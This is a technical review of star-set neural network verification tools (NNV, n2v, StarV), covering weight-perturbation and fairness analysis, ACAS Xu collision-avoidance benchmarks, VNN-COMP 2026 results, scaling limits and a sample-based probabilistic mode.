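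Keeping an image's shape takes less computation than flattening it into a vector, and describes the same set. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. Since this operation is affine, NNV can apply the kernel to the centre and to each basis image separately, adding the bias only to the centre. For example, a 3 × 3 kernel has 9 weights and turns a 28 × 28 grayscale image into a 26 × 26 output. The equivalent matrix for flattened images has 676 rows and 784 columns, or 529,984 entries, nearly all of them zero.

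The number of basis elements limits input size. A clip of four such images has 3,136 pixels. If every pixel can vary independently, the VolumeStar starts with 3,136 basis videos of 3,136 numbers each, almost ten million numbers before the first layer. Tumlin and colleagues tested VolumeStar on a classifier for four-frame videos of handwritten digits. At each of three perturbation sizes, they proved the classifier robust on seven of ten videos, in 35 to 38 seconds on average, and could not determine whether it was robust on the other three.

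A GraphStar describes data attached to the nodes and edges of a graph, such as the power demand at each point of an electricity grid. A basic graph layer mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours. With node features in the rows of a matrix X, it computes

ReLU(AXW + b)

where the fixed matrix A describes the connections and W holds the trained weights. The part inside the ReLU is affine in X, so each basis matrix V_j becomes AV_jW, and the predicate variables stay the same. The ReLU then needs the usual relaxation. Tumlin and colleagues applied this to networks that predict voltages in a standard test grid with 24 connection points, checking that the voltages stay within safe limits when the power values vary slightly.

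### When the weights change

ModelStar uses predicate variables for changes in the weights instead of changes in the input. Suppose a layer computes (W + D)x + b, where D holds unknown errors, each between −ε and ε. The value of neuron i is

W_i x + b_i + Σ_j D_ij x_j

For a fixed input x, this is affine in the errors, so each D_ij can serve as a predicate variable whose basis vector has x_j in position i and zeros elsewhere. For example, a neuron with weights (2, −1), no bias and input (3, 1) has the value 5. If each weight can be off by up to 0.1, the value becomes 5 + 3D₁ + D₂, which ranges from 4.6 to 5.4.

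The perturbed layer's output set is exact in this case. If the input varies too, x_j contains predicate variables of its own, and the formula multiplies them by the errors. A star allows only affine expressions, so NNV must enclose the products in a larger set. The same problem arises when two layers have errors, because the errors in the earlier layer affect the input of the later one.

Weight errors arise when engineers compress a network by storing its weights with fewer bits. With 8 bits, a weight can take 256 values. Rounding to the nearest value causes an error of at most half a step, which is 1/512, or about 0.2 per cent, of the layer's weight range.

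Tumlin and colleagues tested this on a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 1,024, 512, 256, 256 and 256 neurons. They used 100 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and perturbed one layer at a time. With perturbations of up to 0.2 per cent in the fourth layer, ModelStar proved that 69 images always keep their correct label, while an earlier method, Certificated-Robust, proved this for 13. Across the experiment, ModelStar did at least as well as Certificated-Robust and another earlier method, Formal-Robust.

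ModelStar can give each weight its own error range, but the older methods cannot, so the test kept the comparison fair in this respect by using the same range for every weight in the layer. The true answer is unknown for the 31 images that ModelStar failed to verify, because the analysis over-approximates the ReLUs after the perturbed layer.

Each of the 69 proofs allows errors in only one layer, but compression normally rounds every layer, so the proofs do not establish that an 8-bit version of the network would label those images correctly. Perturbing several layers, or a very wide one, adds many variables to the star and makes the later LPs much slower.

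### Fairness as a reachability problem

FairNNV keeps the ordinary sets but changes the specification. Counterfactual fairness requires that a prediction stay the same when only a sensitive attribute, such as a person's sex, changes. Individual fairness also lets the other features vary within a distance ε, so that similar people must receive the same prediction. The Verified Fairness score is the percentage of tested people for whom NNV proves the property.

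Tumlin and colleagues used two small networks trained on the Adult Census dataset, one with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons and the other with a single hidden layer of 50:

| Property | Two-layer network | Seconds per person | One-layer network | Seconds per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 89% | 0.78 | 87% | 0.72 |
| Individual, ε = 0.01 | 87% | 0.89 | 86% | 2.64 |
| Individual, ε = 0.05 | 69% | 2.17 | 71% | 21.75 |
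| Individual, ε = 0.10 | 22% | 5.53 | 27% | 98.70 |

If a sensitive attribute has only two values, running the network once with each value is enough to check counterfactual fairness for a given person. Reachability analysis is more useful for individual fairness, where the other features can take infinitely many values.

Each proof covers every input in the region around one tested person, though VeriVITAL describes these guarantees as holding for all inputs. The score is a percentage of the people tested and does not cover the whole population that the network might be used to assess. FairNNV also does not check group fairness, which compares outcomes between groups.

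### Practical limits

NNV is open source, but it requires MATLAB, which is commercial software. VeriVITAL's *Installation* lists MATLAB 2023a or newer and nine additional toolboxes as requirements, including those for deep learning, optimization and parallel computing. The probabilistic mode also requires Python. Users can run NNV on the online service CodeOcean without installing MATLAB, but the latest version that VeriVITAL links to there dates from 2023.

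NNV3 cannot analyze attention layers, which transformers use to relate the parts of their input to one another. This excludes large language models and many recent image classifiers. VeriVITAL's *Supported Architectures & Layers* includes vision transformers among the supported networks, but its detailed list of layers contains no attention layer. Tumlin and colleagues say that NNV3 cannot analyze attention layers and that work on transformers has started.

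Support for fixed-point arithmetic is also missing. Many small devices calculate with whole numbers and a fixed scale, rounding after each operation. ModelStar can account for rounding in the stored weights but not for rounding during the calculation, so it cannot fully verify a compressed network as it runs on such a device.

### n2v and StarV

The Vanderbilt group has begun to move its methods to Python, the language in which most researchers train networks. Its new tool, n2v, works directly with PyTorch and needs no commercial licence. The team describes it as NNV's successor in the report by Ladner and colleagues. It offers exact and approximate analysis with stars, zonotopes and boxes, as well as a probabilistic mode. It solves LPs in batches with the open-source solver HiGHS.

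n2v also searches for counterexamples with projected gradient descent. This method starts from an input and repeatedly moves it in the direction that brings the output closer to the unsafe set. Whenever a step leaves the allowed input set, the method moves the input back inside. Such a search can reach small unsafe regions that random samples would probably miss, though it can also get stuck before it reaches one. NNV and n2v both took part in the 2026 competition, so the older tool remains in use.

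StarV is a separate Python tool from the University of Florida and Toyota. Its project lead, Hoang-Dung Tran, was also first author on the 2020 NNV paper. *StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues, reimplements the star methods of NNV and nnenum and adds a way to compute the probability of a violation.

A ProbStar is a star whose predicate variables follow a truncated Gaussian distribution, a bell curve cut off at fixed limits. In the two-neuron example, a uniformly random input violates the limit y < 1.5 about 14 per cent of the time. With a Gaussian centred on the input square, the probability is lower because the unsafe inputs lie near the edge. The method computes this probability by adding up the probability of the unsafe part of each output star, which requires every star in the exact reachable set. A faster version drops stars whose probability falls below a chosen threshold.

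ProbStar calculates the probability from the network's weights, but it works only for piecewise-linear networks, and the user has to supply the distribution. NNV3's probabilistic mode instead relies on samples and works with any kind of network.

StarV also reduces the memory needed for large images. When only some pixels can change, the basis images are almost all zeros, and StarV's SparseImageStar format stores only the nonzero entries. Tran, Choi and colleagues used this format on a local computer to verify the robustness of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, against changes to as many as 3,000 pixels.

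## Results on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Forty-five small networks that imitate its decisions have become the most common test for neural network verifiers, and many of the timings in the previous sections come from them. Most verifiers have run on these networks, so the results allow a fairly direct comparison between star methods and the alternatives.

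### The networks and their properties

The original system looks up its decisions in a table of about two gigabytes, which is a lot for aircraft hardware. According to Katz and colleagues, the networks that replace it need less than three megabytes in total. Each network has five inputs, which describe an encounter between the aircraft that carries the system (the ownship) and another aircraft (the intruder):

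- the distance between them
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading
- the intruder's heading, also relative to the ownship's
- the ownship's speed
- the intruder's speed

The five outputs are scores for five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn is needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score, whereas a classifier usually picks the highest. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, or 300 hidden neurons, and a total of 13,305 weights and biases.

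The right advisory also depends on the previous advisory and on the time left until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. The designers trained a separate network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine time values. Network 1-7, for example, applies when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the time is the seventh value.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks in 2017. The first four apply to many networks, and the last column gives the number that satisfy each one, according to the verdicts that Ladner and colleagues published in 2026:

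| Property | Encounter | Requirement | Networks that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The intruder is at least 55,948 feet (17 km) away and much slower than the ownship | The score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 of 45 |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | "Clear of conflict" never has the highest score | 6 of 45 |
| 3 | The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the ownship | "Clear of conflict" never has the lowest score | 42 of 45 |
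| 4 | The intruder is equally close and almost straight ahead, but flying away at a lower speed | "Clear of conflict" never has the lowest score | 42 of 45 |

Properties 3 and 4 require the system to order a turn when another aircraft is close ahead. Networks 1-7, 1-8 and 1-9 violate both. These networks cover the longest times until loss of vertical separation, when the aircraft are at safely different altitudes and a turn may be unnecessary. Katz and colleagues did not apply the two properties to them, so the violations are not necessarily faults. Later experiments include all 45 networks for simplicity.

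A network that violates property 2 gives "clear of conflict" the worst score for some distant, slow intruder, so it would command an unnecessary turn.

For property 1, the unsafe set is the half-space where the first score exceeds 1,500. For property 3, it is the intersection of four half-spaces, one for each other advisory, where "clear of conflict" scores no higher than that advisory. Each set is a single polytope, so the verifier only has to test each output star against that polytope.

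These networks became the standard test for several reasons. They come from a real safety-critical application, and an aviation engineer could read and dispute their properties. They are small enough for exact methods but were hard for the first solvers. Ladner and colleagues note that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Katz and colleagues also published their running times, which gave later developers a baseline.

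### The 2020 experiment

In 2020, Tran and colleagues tested NNV on properties 3 and 4 for all 45 networks, using four cores of a desktop computer. They left properties 1 and 2 out of the main table, partly to save space and partly because they took a long time to run. These properties allow the intruder to be in any direction with any heading, so their input sets make many more neurons unstable.

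The times below are totals for all 45 networks:

| Method | Property 3: proved | Seconds | Property 4: proved | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 42 | 28,454 | 42 | 11,880 |
| Marabou | 42 | 19,466 | 42 | 8,470 |
| Marabou, divide and conquer | 42 | 111,880 | 42 | 25,110 |
| ReluVal | 42 | 416 | 42 | 27 |
| NNV, exact star | 42 | 1,371 | 42 | 470 |
| NNV, approximate star | 29 | 52 | 32 | 19 |
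| NNV, DeepPoly method | 10 or 19 | 72 | 0 | 7 |
| NNV, zonotope | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

The first five methods are complete, and each also found the three violations of each property. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, has a divide-and-conquer mode that splits a problem into parts, but this did not help here. On network 1-1, this mode took about 20 hours for property 3, while ordinary Marabou took one hour.

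The exact star method was about 21 times faster than Reluplex on property 3 and 25 times faster on property 4. In 2019, Tran and colleagues had reported that it was 19 times faster on average on a multi-core machine. Some of this advantage probably comes from parallel computing, since the exact star method was slightly slower than Reluplex in their single-core run that year.

ReluVal, which bounds the outputs with symbolic intervals and repeatedly halves the input set, was about three times faster than exact stars on property 3 and 17 times faster on property 4. It was faster on 43 of the 45 networks for property 3. The clearest exception was network 3-6, where ReluVal took 139 seconds and exact stars took 8. The methods can be slow on different networks because the star method's running time depends on the number of linear pieces, while ReluVal's depends on how many times it has to halve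 the input set before its bounds are tight enough.

Tran and colleagues also point out that approximate stars were eight times faster than ReluVal on property 3. This speedup overstates the method's advantage, because approximate stars left 13 safe networks undecided, while ReluVal left none. Approximate stars still did much better than zonotopes, another incomplete method, which proved property 3 for only two networks.

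### Easy and hard networks

All 45 networks have the same shape, but the exact method's running time varied widely between them. For property 3, the reachable set of network 1-1 had 70,631 stars and took 398.5 seconds to compute, while that of network 5-7 had 88 stars and took 1.81 seconds. Even 70,631 is tiny compared with the 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns that 300 neurons could have in principle.

Thirty of the networks took less than ten seconds each. Three others, 1-1, 1-2 and 3-2, together took more than half of the total time. For networks with more than 10,000 stars, the analysis took between three and six milliseconds per star, so the number of stars largely determined the running time.

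The number of pieces in the exact set also predicts where the approximate method succeeds. On property 3, approximate stars verified every safe network with fewer than 1,800 pieces and none with more than 8,000. This is probably because unstable neurons cause both the splits in the exact set and the error in the approximate one.

Trying the approximate method first has limited benefit because it mostly removes problems that the exact method would have solved quickly anyway. If Tran and colleagues had run approximate stars on all 45 networks and exact stars only on the 16 that remained undecided, the total time for property 3 would have fallen from 1,371 seconds to about 1,220. The nnenum tool gains more from approximation because it also uses approximation on parts of a hard problem.

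### An inconsistency in the published counts

The 2020 paper gives conflicting counts of the networks for which the DeepPoly method proved property 3. The summary table gives 10, while the text and the network-by-network results in the appendix give 19.

The appendix entries are also hard to reconcile with the theory. An approximate star always lies inside the set that DeepPoly's relaxation describes, so approximate stars should prove everything that DeepPoly proves. But the appendix lists networks 1-1, 1-2 and 1-3 as proved by DeepPoly and undecided by approximate stars. Unless numerical errors or a difference in the code explains this, some of the 19 entries are wrong. The lower figure is more plausible, though the paper doesn't confirm it, and approximate stars proved more networks under either figure.

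### The 2026 comparison with MathWorks

Tumlin and colleagues returned to properties 3 and 4 in their 2026 paper on NNV3. They used 20 networks for each property, a limit of 900 seconds per problem, and a computer with a 24-core processor. These are the results for property 3:

| Method | Proved | Violated | Unknown | Timeout | Mean seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact-star | 8 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 58.23 |
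| approx-star | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0.69 |
| relax-star, half the LPs skipped | 1 | 2 | 17 | 0 | 0.30 |
| MathWorks library | 0 | 3 | 17 | 0 | 0.06 |

The approximate star method proved more networks safe than the exact method, which timed out on nine. On property 4, both methods proved nine networks safe. On the other eight safe networks, the exact method timed out and the approximate method returned "unknown" after less than a second on average.

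Skipping half the LPs did not reduce the number of proofs on the reinforcement-learning benchmark. On the ACAS Xu networks it reduced the number from ten to one, possibly because errors accumulate over the six hidden layers.

The MathWorks library did not prove either property in any problem. It computes a separate range for each output, so proving property 3 requires some other advisory's highest possible score to be below the lowest possible score for "clear of conflict", and the ranges were too wide to show this. The library took less than a tenth of a second per problem, so it is still useful as a first test.

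### Timeouts without an explanation

The exact method's nine timeouts are surprising because in 2020 the same method finished property 3 on every network in at most 398.5 seconds each, on an older computer with four cores.

Tumlin and colleagues do not name their 20 networks, but they are probably the first 20, from 1-1 to 3-2. Approximate stars proved exactly ten of these for property 3 and nine for property 4 in 2020, the same counts as in 2026. If so, the exact method took 51 seconds per network on average in 2020, including the hardest ones. In 2026, the 11 runs that finished averaged 58 seconds. (This mean must leave out the timeouts, because nine runs of 900 seconds would alone raise it above 400.)

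The paper gives no reason for the slowdown. It could have come from the number of parallel workers, the choice of LP solver, a memory limit in the software container or a change in the code. Until someone repeats the experiment, the timeouts are weak evidence about the exact star algorithm itself.

### How the competition works

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, has taken place every year since 2020. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. Teams submit tools with installation scripts, and the organisers run the tools.

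The time limits of a benchmark can total at most six hours. Testing properties 1 to 4 on 45 networks each and properties 5 to 10 on one network each gives 186 ACAS Xu instances, so the limit is 116 seconds per instance. Each team chooses one of three cloud machines of equal cost. In 2026, NNV and n2v ran on a machine with 32 virtual processors and a GPU, and nnenum ran on one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU.

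A tool earns ten points for a correct verdict and loses 150 for a wrong one. Speed within the time limit does not affect the score. For each benchmark, the organisers then express each tool's points as a percentage of the best tool's points, so that every benchmark has the same weight in the final ranking.

In 2026, the organisers tightened the rules for counterexamples. Previously, they accepted inputs slightly outside the allowed set to compensate for rounding. Two contradictory answers could therefore both be correct, because one tool could prove the property for the exact set while another found a violation just outside it. Ladner and colleagues now require the input to satisfy the specification exactly, and they run the network on it with a fixed version of the same software. If the output misses the unsafe set by no more than 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample keeps its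 points, but its answer cannot be used as evidence against a tool that returned "proved".

### The 2026 results

Of the 186 instances, 139 have true properties and 47 have violated ones:

| Tool | Main method | Proved | Violated | Solved | Penalties | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Bound propagation, branch and bound | 139 | 47 | 186 | 0 | 1,860 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 139 | 47 | 186 | 0 | 1,860 |
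| Vibecheck | Several, with branch and bound | 139 | 47 | 186 | 0 | 1,860 |
| CORA | Zonotopes with splitting | 137 | 47 | 184 | 0 | 1,840 |
| NeuralSAT | Search in the style of SAT solvers | 139 | 44 | 183 | 0 | 1,830 |
| nnenum | Star sets | 139 | 44 | 183 | 1 | 1,680 |
| Bright | Bound propagation, branch and bound | 133 | 46 | 179 | 0 | 1,790 |
| ACT | Branch and bound | 132 | 46 | 178 | 3 | 1,330 |
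| NNV | Star sets | 130 | 47 | 177 | 0 | 1,770 |
| SobolBox | Sampling and optimisation | 115 | 42 | 157 | 0 | 1,570 |
| n2v | Star sets | 80 | 38 | 118 | 0 | 1,180 |
| SuperSimple | Gradient search, bounds without splitting | 54 | 38 | 92 | 0 | 920 |
| Agate | Intervals with input splitting | 85 | 0 | 85 | 46 | −6,050 |

NNV solved six fewer instances than nnenum but scored higher because nnenum received one penalty, for property 2 on network 1-5. The network violates that property, but the published results do not show whether nnenum wrongly declared it safe or found a violation but failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate's 46 penalties are an example of the second problem, which its developer attributes to a late bug that corrupted the counterexamples.

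SobolBox reached its 115 "proved" verdicts by sampling inputs and searching for the extreme values of each output. It returns "proved" if the range it finds does not overlap the unsafe set. The true range may be wider, so its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". None of them turned out to be wrong on ACAS Xu, and the tool received full points for them, so a high score shows that a tool's answers were right but not that it proved them.

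The benchmark no longer separates the best tools. Even on property 2 for network 3-3, one of the hardest instances, the three leading tools took only 13 to 18 seconds. SuperSimple solved almost half of the instances with a short counterexample search and no splitting. Another benchmark in the 2026 competition, ReluSplitter, rewrites ACAS Xu networks so that they compute the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes the same properties harder to prove.

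### The same sets in three tools

NNV, nnenum and n2v all use star sets, but their results differ widely. The published times for single instances show which true properties each tool proved:

| Property | True instances | nnenum | NNV | n2v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 44 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 42 | 42 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 42 | 42 | 41 | 40 |
| 5 to 10 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Since nnenum proved all 139 instances, star sets are sufficient for the whole benchmark at 116 seconds per instance. NNV and n2v must have fallen short because of how they use the sets. Both offer the same star analyses and ran on the same type of machine, but NNV proved 50 more instances than n2v. Almost all of the difference comes from property 1, which has large input sets. n2v was new to the competition in 2026, so its result may reflect its age and settings more than its design.

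NNV has improved on property 1 since 2020, when Tran and colleagues left that property out of their main table. In the competition, NNV proved it for 44 networks, most in under 25 seconds. Ladner and colleagues do not report which settings the NNV team chose for this benchmark.

The competition results also make it unlikely that NNV has become slower in general. In 2020, approximate stars left 13 safe networks undecided for property 3. NNV proved 11 of them safe in the competition, each in less than 32 seconds, so a more precise step must have finished in that time. It took 21 seconds on network 3-2, where the exact method took 184 seconds in 2020. NNV failed on 1-1, the hardest network in 2020, and on 1-3, which the exact method finished in 46 seconds that year. The failure on 1-3 is unexplained, as are the timeouts in the NNV3 paper.

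NNV spends much of its running time on easy problems on work other than computing with sets. Every proof took at least 17.6 seconds, even though the published times already exclude a measured start-up overhead. For property 3 on network 2-4, NNV took 17.9 seconds and nnenum took 0.01 seconds. The exact analysis of that network had taken 2.4 seconds in 2020, so the rest is probably fixed work such as starting MATLAB's parallel workers. This does not lower NNV's competition score, but it would matter to an engineer with thousands of small problems.

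The three tools rank differently at finding counterexamples. NNV found all 47, each in seven to nine seconds. nnenum found 44, and n2v found 38 despite its gradient-based search. Random sampling can cover the input set reasonably well because the networks have only five inputs, though it is often a weak method.

These differences don't come from a controlled experiment. nnenum had twice as many virtual processors as NNV, and it mixes exact and approximate sets. On network 1-1 with property 3, nnenum finished in 2.4 seconds, while NNV took 398.5 seconds in 2020 to build all 70,631 stars. But nnenum did not have to build the complete reachable set, which still requires computing every piece.

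Compared with bound propagation, nnenum does best on small input sets. On most of the true instances of property 3, nnenum ran without a GPU and was still faster than α,β-CROWN, the overall winner of the competition. On property 1, α,β-CROWN usually took about two seconds per network, while nnenum took up to 78 seconds.

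## Larger networks and the limits of scaling

The ACAS Xu networks have only 300 hidden neurons and five inputs. Larger networks are usually harder to verify, but the number of parameters is a poor predictor of difficulty. In the 2026 competition, NNV proved all 45 true properties of three convolutional networks with at least 60,000 parameters each, but none of the 68 true properties of a network with 275 parameters.

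### What makes a star analysis expensive

Most of the cost comes from five quantities:

- The number of unstable neurons, which can multiply the stars in an exact analysis and enlarges the LPs in an approximate one.
- The number of inputs that can vary. Each one adds a predicate variable to every LP and a basis vector to every layer.
- The width of the input set. A wide box needs no more constraints than a narrow one, but it widens the neurons' ranges, so more of them cross zero.
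- The number of LPs, which can reach two per neuron for every star.
- Memory. In a layer of n neurons, the basis of a star with m predicate variables consists of n × m numbers.

The number of weights matters less, because it mainly affects the matrix products, and these usually take less time than the LPs.

### NNV's overall result in 2026

NNV came fifth of 13 tools in the competition's regular track, with 1,149.5 points against 2,344.0 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. The maximum was 2,400 points, or 100 for each of 24 benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues report that NNV solved 1,991 of the 3,373 instances and α,β-CROWN solved 3,164.

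Most of the gap between NNV and α,β-CROWN is in proofs. NNV found 963 violations, 81 per cent as many as α,β-CROWN, but returned "proved" only 1,028 times, 52 per cent as many. It solved no instances on five benchmarks.

These are the numbers of true properties that NNV, nnenum and the best tool proved on eight of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | NNV | nnenum | Best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
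| lsnc_relu | 275 | 6 | 0 | Did not enter | 68 |
| cersyve | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| sat_relu | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 0 | 3 | 50 |
| safenlp | 4,000 | 30 | 254 | 262 | 418 |
| tllverifybench | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 8 | 3 | 20 |
| collins_rul_cnn | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| cora | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 0 | 21 | 25 |
| metaroom | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 92 | 50 | 93 |

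The published scores do not separate timeouts, crashes and "unknown" verdicts, so the reasons for NNV's failures have to be inferred from the benchmarks' design and other tools' results.

### Small networks with wide input sets

The lsnc_relu network combines a drone controller, a small network that approximates the drone's motion, and a Lyapunov function V, which measures distance from the target state and must keep decreasing for the drone to settle there. Each specification covers a ring of states where V lies between two limits. The ring surrounds the target, so the smallest box containing it includes states on every side of the target. Many neurons probably have ReLU inputs that are positive for some states in this box and negative for others.

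A network with 275 parameters is too small to exhaust a computer's memory at the start of the analysis, and with six inputs the LPs are small. The likely obstacle is therefore the width of the input set and the splits it causes. PyRAT, which uses zonotopes, proved none of the 68 properties either, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all of them.

The time limit of less than 30 seconds per instance may have contributed, since NNV's fastest proof on ACAS Xu took 17.6 seconds. But NNV proved 254 properties on safenlp, a benchmark of small text classifiers, with a 20-second limit, so a short limit does not by itself prevent proofs.

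Cersyve fits the same pattern. Its networks are safety certificates for control systems, and their specifications cover the whole permitted range of states. NNV proved one of the six properties that hold.

The sat_relu networks encode 3-SAT formulas, with inputs between 0 and 1. NNV found all 50 violations but proved none of the 50 true properties. The exact and approximate methods fail on these networks for different reasons.

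The exact method produces too many stars to compute. For each variable x_k, the network contains the neuron ReLU(2x_k − 1), which switches from inactive to active at x_k = ½. The variables are independent, so these neurons can be active or inactive in any combination, and a formula with v variables produces at least 2ᵛ stars. For 100 variables, this is about 10³⁰.

The approximate method cannot prove any of these properties, however long it runs, if every clause has three parts. The unsafe set requires y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, where

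y₂ = Σ ( x_k − h_k ), with h_k = ReLU(2x_k − 1)

Over the interval from 0 to 1, the triangle relaxation allows any h_k up to x_k. At x_k = ½, the true value of h_k is 0, but the triangle also allows ½, which makes y₂ zero. Every clause neuron can output 0 at the same point, so y₁ = 1. The relaxed set always contains this spurious counterexample, so the verdict is "unknown".

Five tools proved all 50 properties. One of them, NeuralSAT, uses conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from SAT solvers. When a combination of neuron modes leads to a contradiction, the program records the reason as a new rule, which can exclude many other combinations without examining them. Exact star analysis does not record such rules and processes each nonempty piece separately.

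The tllverifybench networks have only two inputs, but the input set is the whole square [−2, 2]². Each network combines N linear functions by taking minimums and maximums, with N from 8 to 64. ReLUs perform the comparisons, so they switch on or off along the lines where two functions are equal. Eight functions form 28 pairs, and 28 lines can divide the plane into 407 regions. With 64 functions, there are 2,016 pairs and up to about two million regions. This growth would explain why NNV proved only eight of the 20 true properties, although Ladner and colleagues do not list its results by N.

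PyRAT proved all 20, and CORA proved 19. Both can split the input set, which works well with two inputs because a few cuts make the boxes small.

### Large networks with small input sets

The Collins networks estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last from a series of sensor readings. They have 400 to 800 inputs, but the robustness specifications vary only 2 to 16 of them. The initial star therefore has few basis vectors, and most neurons probably keep the same mode throughout the set. NNV solved all 62 instances.

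Tumlin and colleagues also ran approximate stars on 62 instances of this benchmark, with an average time of 0.29 seconds. They report ten properties proved, 47 violated and five unknown, whereas the competition found 45 true and 17 violated. If the instances were the same, at least 30 of their reported violations must be mistaken or mislabelled. They may have used a different set, since the benchmark's script draws specifications at random, but they do not discuss the discrepancy.

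Metaroom classifies objects in a room while the camera moves very slightly, by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. All 5,376 inputs can change, but most change by tiny amounts. NNV proved 92 of the 93 true properties, which suggests that it can handle a large number of inputs when the input set is narrow.

NNV's failure to prove any property in the cora benchmark is harder to explain. The networks classify images and have seven layers of 250 ReLUs, or 1,750 in all. Analysing one with an approximate star may need up to 3,500 LPs, each with at least 784 variables for handwritten digits or 3,072 for colour images, and the time limit was 30 seconds per instance. But nnenum, which also uses star sets on a CPU, proved 21 of the 25 properties that the best tools proved. SuperSimple also proved 21, using linear bounds and no splitting.

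Most of these properties therefore need neither exact analysis nor a GPU, so NNV's choice of method or its fixed running time is a more likely cause than the star representation.

The ReluSplitter benchmark, which includes networks rewritten to have more unstable neurons, comes closest to isolating their effect. NNV proved 51 of the benchmark's 96 true properties, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 96. The benchmark mixes original and rewritten networks from four sources, so the published totals don't show how much the rewriting alone slowed NNV down.

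### OVAL21 and VGG16

Tumlin and colleagues also tested approximate stars on 30 instances of OVAL21, a set of convolutional networks from the 2021 competition, with a limit of 15 minutes:

| Method | Proved | Violated | Unknown | Timeout | Mean seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| approx-star | 0 | 10 | 14 | 6 | 33.47 |
| MathWorks library | 0 | 9 | 21 | 0 | 0.28 |

The MathWorks library's interval bounds did almost as well and require much less computation. A relaxation without splitting is evidently too loose for these properties, whether or not it uses LPs. Tumlin and colleagues did not report results for the exact method here, so the test doesn't show what NNV's full sequence of methods would achieve.

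VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, has long been used as evidence that star sets can handle large networks. The 2020 paper that introduced ImageStars verified the network's robustness for small sets of images derived from adversarial attacks, and StarV later verified it with as many as 3,000 pixels changed.

The 2026 competition gave a less favourable result. Its vggnet16 benchmark has 18 instances, which allow changes to anywhere from one pixel value to all 150,528, and each has a 20-minute time limit. α,β-CROWN proved all 18, Vibecheck 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT 15 each. NNV and nnenum also entered but solved none.

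An ordinary ImageStar for the largest of these sets would not fit in memory. If every pixel value can vary, the basis has 150,528 images of 150,528 numbers each. At eight bytes per number, this takes 181 gigabytes before the first layer, more than the 128 gigabytes on the machine running NNV. The first layer turns each image into 64 channels, or 3.2 million numbers, which raises the total to almost four terabytes.

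With one varying value, the basis after the first layer takes only 26 megabytes. NNV failed on these instances too, so the memory for the input basis cannot be the only cause. Each unstable neuron adds another basis image as the star passes through the network, and these additions may use up the available memory or time.

The earlier results and the 2026 failure are consistent because the input sets were different. NNV can propagate some input sets through a network as large as VGG16, but whether it can complete a proof also depends on how many pixels vary, how far they vary, and how many neurons become unstable as a result.

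### The probabilistic mode

For networks that are too large for any of its sound methods, NNV3 has a mode that relies on samples. Navid Hashemi and colleagues at Vanderbilt developed the method. Instead of passing a set through the original network f, the program approximates f with a much smaller network g, called a surrogate, and uses samples to estimate how far the two differ. VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory* describes these steps:

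1. Sample inputs from X, run f on them, and train g to reproduce the outputs.
2. Compute the reachable set of g with ordinary star methods.
3. Draw a fresh calibration sample of m inputs, and measure the error f(x) − g(x) at each.
4. Choose an error size that nearly all the calibration errors stay within, and build a box of that size.
5. Add the box to the star, so that the result contains every sum of a point from the star and a point from the box.

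The last step inflates the star by the chosen error in every output direction, using one extra predicate variable per output. If a network has several outputs, the program first scales each output's error by its typical size in the training data. The score for an input is then the largest of these scaled errors.

*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) also describes an earlier version that has no surrogate and builds a box directly around the sampled outputs. A box fits poorly when the outputs depend on each other. The surrogate's star can follow the shape of the output set, so the box only has to cover the surrogate's errors, which are usually much smaller than the outputs.

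In both versions, the training inputs may come from any distribution. The calibration inputs must come from the distribution that the guarantee refers to.

The two-neuron example used earlier, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) over the square [−1, 1]², shows what can go wrong. The same function can be written as

y = x₁ + max(|x₁|, |x₂|)

Suppose the surrogate is g(x) = x₁ + ½, whose range is −0.5 to 1.5. For inputs drawn uniformly from the square, the error |y − g| is uniform between 0 and 0.5, so it is at most 0.4995 for exactly 99.9 per cent of the inputs. Extending the surrogate's range by 0.4995 at each end gives an interval from −0.9995 to 1.9995.

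This interval contains negative values, which the network never outputs, but omits real outputs at and just below 2. A verifier using it would report the claim "y is always below 1.9996" as proved, although the claim is false for about one input in 10,000. The inflated set is therefore not an over-approximation, even though it may be too large in most places.

Segmentation networks need a further step because they have so many outputs. One that VeriVITAL mentions has 720 × 960 × 12, or about 8.3 million. The program finds a small number of directions along which the outputs vary most and trains the surrogate on those. The calibration step must then cover the variation left out, as well as the surrogate's other errors.

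### A guarantee with two probabilities

The calibration sample is random, so it could by chance contain unusually small errors and produce a box that is too small. The guarantee therefore uses two probabilities. Coverage is the probability that a new random input has its output inside the set. Confidence is the probability that the calibration sample produces a set with at least the required coverage.

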